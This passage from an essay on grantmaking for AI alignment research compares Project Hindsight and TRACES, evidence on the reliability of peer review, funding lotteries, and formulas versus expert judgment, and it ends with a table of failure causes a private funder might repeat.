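Wildavsky's advice suits an alignment funder better than Johnson's order would. A funder with 200 grants could analyze only the five largest or most doubtful ones. If the person who approves grants has not asked for an analysis and doesn't plan to use it, the analyst should probably work on something else.

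### Two histories of successful research

A research funder might instead trace successful inventions back to the work that made them possible. Two American studies tried this in the 1960s and reached opposite conclusions about basic science.

In Project Hindsight, the Defense Department examined 20 weapons systems and identified 710 research "events" that had contributed to them. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who reported the results in *Science* in 1967, classified 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Almost all of the science was aimed at a practical need, and only about two of the 710 events (0.3%) came from undirected research.

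The National Science Foundation, which funds basic science, paid for a different study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (TRACES, 1968). The researchers studied five innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the video recorder and the electron microscope, and identified about 340 events that led to them. They classified 70% of the events as research with no practical mission, 20% as mission-oriented research, and 10% as development and application.

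Much of the difference comes from how far back the researchers looked. Hindsight covered roughly 20 years, while TRACES covered about 50. In TRACES, basic research peaked 20 to 30 years before an innovation, and about 90% of it was complete ten years before the innovation. Suppose an invention depended on ten basic discoveries made 25 to 40 years earlier and ten engineering advances from the past 20 years. A 20-year study would credit only the engineering, while a 50-year study would credit both equally.

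The studies also chose very different inventions, and each result suited the organisation that paid for it. Later studies also disagreed. Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps (1976) found that 41% of the key papers behind major advances in heart and lung medicine reported work that had no clinical aim at the time. Jonathan Grant and colleagues later applied similar ideas to advances in the care of newborn babies and put the share of basic research at between 2% and 21%, depending on the method.

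Even with an agreed period and definition, such counts would not tell a funder where to put the next dollar, because they leave out the research that failed. Suppose a funder supports 1,000 basic projects, of which seven contribute to an invention, and 100 applied projects, of which three do. Basic research then produced 70% of the useful events. But an applied project was about four times as likely to produce one:

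Basic: 7 / 1,000 = 0.7%

Applied: 3 / 100 = 3%

Someone who traced today's AI safety methods back over three years would probably find many evaluations and little theory, but might find the opposite over a longer period. A funder should choose the period before counting anything, based on when it needs results, and should include the projects that led nowhere.

### How good is expert judgment?

Most research funders ask experts to review proposals and then let a panel or a staff member decide. Researchers have studied this process far more closely than most formal alternatives.

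In *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (1981), Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon took 150 proposals the National Science Foundation had already decided on, about half of them funded, and sent them to a second set of reviewers. The new reviews would have reversed about a quarter of the decisions. Tossing a coin would have reversed about half, so the two sets of reviewers agreed more often than they would by chance, but much less than applicants might hope.

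Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) found even less agreement. They asked 43 reviewers to assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). On average, two scores for the same application were no more alike than two scores for different applications. But NIH had eventually funded all 25, so they were probably all good. Elena Erosheva and colleagues (2021) showed that agreement can fall close to zero when all the proposals are good, even if reviewers can reliably tell strong proposals from weak ones.

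Whether the scores predict results matters more than agreement, and studies conflict on this too. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) examined more than 130,000 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. A score that was worse by one standard deviation was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-on patents, after controlling for the researchers' past record. Ferric Fang and colleagues (2016) reanalysed the grants in the top 20% of scores and found that the scores were very poor at separating productive projects from unproductive ones.

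Both findings can be true, because a weak relationship can show up clearly across 130,000 grants and still be of little help in choosing between two good ones. Both studies used surrogates for useful research, such as citations, and neither could show what the rejected applicants would have done with the money.

Reviews take a lot of time, mostly from applicants. Danielle Herbert and colleagues (2013) estimated that Australian scientists spent 550 working years preparing 3,727 proposals for a single national funding round, most of which were rejected.

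### Drawing lots

If reviewers can't tell which of the good proposals are better, a funder could choose among them at random. Nicholas Graves and colleagues (2011) estimated that in an earlier Australian round, 9% of proposals would always have won funding, 61% would never have won it, and the other 29% depended on which panel members gave scores. That supports a lottery among the middle group and ordinary review for the rest.

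The Health Research Council of New Zealand began doing something like this in 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas. Reviewers check that each proposal is viable and potentially transformative, and the council draws lots among those that pass. Mengyao Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed the applicants and found that 63% of those who replied accepted a lottery for these grants, but only 40% wanted one for other kinds of grant.

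Most of the evidence on lotteries concerns their cost, fairness and acceptance, with little on whether lottery winners do better or worse research. Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom (2019) used a mathematical model to argue that scientists competing for scarce grants can waste almost as much effort on proposals as the funded research is worth, and that a lottery would reduce the waste. Their argument is strongest where reviewers are poor at predicting results.

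A lottery can also help an alignment funder learn what its money achieved. If the funder draws lots among 40 similar proposals and supports 20, it can later compare the funded and unfunded projects. The economist Pierre Azoulay has urged science funders to run experiments of this kind. But a lottery would be a bad way to choose among all alignment proposals. If one project is worth a thousand times as much as the typical one and reviewers have even a modest chance of recognising it, the funder should rely on the reviewers' judgment.

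### What should a formula have to beat?

Critics of Oregon compared its list with a sensible ranking that nobody had produced. A fairer comparison is with what the funder would otherwise do. Suppose a funder has to choose one of ten research directions, and their true values have a standard deviation of 2 basis points. If the values and scores follow normal distributions, the highest of ten scores will be about 1.54 standard deviations above the average. The expected gain over a random choice is then:

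Gain = correlation between score and true value × 1.54 × 2 basis points

| How the funder chooses | Correlation with true value | Gain in basis points |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 0 | 0 |
| Staff judgment | 0.20 | 0.6 |
| Formula | 0.30 | 0.9 |
| Average of formula and judgment, with independent errors | 0.34 | 1.1 |

A formula with a correlation of 0.3 would usually miss the best direction and make some embarrassing mistakes, but in this example it would still be better than the staff's judgment. At the earlier threshold of $50 million per basis point, the difference of 0.3 basis points is worth about $15 million. If the two correlations were swapped, the funder should trust its staff more, but it would still gain by taking the formula into account.

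Research on prediction gives some reason to expect formulas to do well. William Grove and colleagues (2000) reviewed 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared experts' predictions with those from a formula or other fixed rule. The fixed rules were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts were clearly better in only a small minority of studies. Robyn Dawes had shown in 1979 that even crude formulas that weight every factor equally can beat expert judgment.

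That evidence doesn't transfer easily to alignment. The people who built those formulas usually knew from past outcomes which factors were worth including. An alignment funder doesn't know whether a team's publication record, say, predicts lower risk from AI. It could test a formula on shorter-term outcomes, such as whether developers adopt a team's methods within two years, and record its staff's predictions at the same time. If only the formula's predictions are written down, people will notice its mistakes and overlook the staff's.

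### Which failures would a private alignment funder repeat?

The causes of these failures fall into five groups, and a private funder would avoid only some of them:

| Cause | Example | Risk for a private alignment funder |
|---|---|---|
| Poor data | Oregon's value for a capped tooth | Very high |
| Wrong unit | Hindsight and TRACES counting events | High |
| Political override | The Cancer Drugs Fund | Lower, but donors can do it too |
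| Gaming | Memoranda that justified earlier decisions | Moderate, and higher if the formula controls the money |
| Excess cost | PPBS across the whole government | Avoidable if the funder is selective |

Poor data would be a bigger problem for an alignment funder than it was in Oregon. The commission could ask hundreds of medical specialists what usually happens to patients with and without a treatment. An alignment funder has no such experience to consult, so it should expect errors as large as the one for tooth caps. These errors will also be harder to recognise, because most people know roughly how bad a broken tooth is but have little sense of how much a basis point matters.

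Oregon used a reasonable unit but measured it badly. Hindsight and TRACES counted events, which did not measure value. Counting papers, benchmark scores or research years would repeat that mistake, even if the counts were accurate.

A private funder is much freer from politics. It has no voters, and no federal department can tell it to remove a survey from its method, but its donors can overrule it. In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, withdrew from several smaller causes that Open Philanthropy had supported. The rule of rescue can also affect private grantmaking, because it is easier to picture a team that will close next month without a renewal than a new team that the same money could start. Coefficient Giving's staff know their grantees personally, which probably makes the urge to rescue them harder to resist.

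Gaming gets worse as more money depends on a number. After the English health service set a target for ambulances to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, some ambulance services recorded suspiciously many arrivals just before the limit. Investigators found that about a third of services had been "correcting" their times (Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, 2006). In Oregon, some doctors got around the list by recording a diagnosis that it covered. An alignment team whose renewal depends on a benchmark has a similar reason to tune its method to the test. A funder can have outsiders run tests that the team hasn't seen.

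The funder's own staff can also game a formula. An investigator who already likes a proposal can double its estimated value by raising the estimated chance of success from 10% to 20%, just as federal officials wrote memoranda to justify decisions they had already made. It would help to have the investigator record the estimates before meeting the team, and to have a colleague make separate ones. Informal judgment has the same bias, but it doesn't produce a number that a colleague can question.

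Cost is the easiest of the five to control. If an investigator at Coefficient Giving directs $30 million a year, a six-week analysis like those in the British value-of-information pilots would take time in which the investigator could have directed about $3.5 million in grants. That might be worthwhile before committing $160 million to an organisation like Resolution, but it makes little sense for a $500,000 grant.
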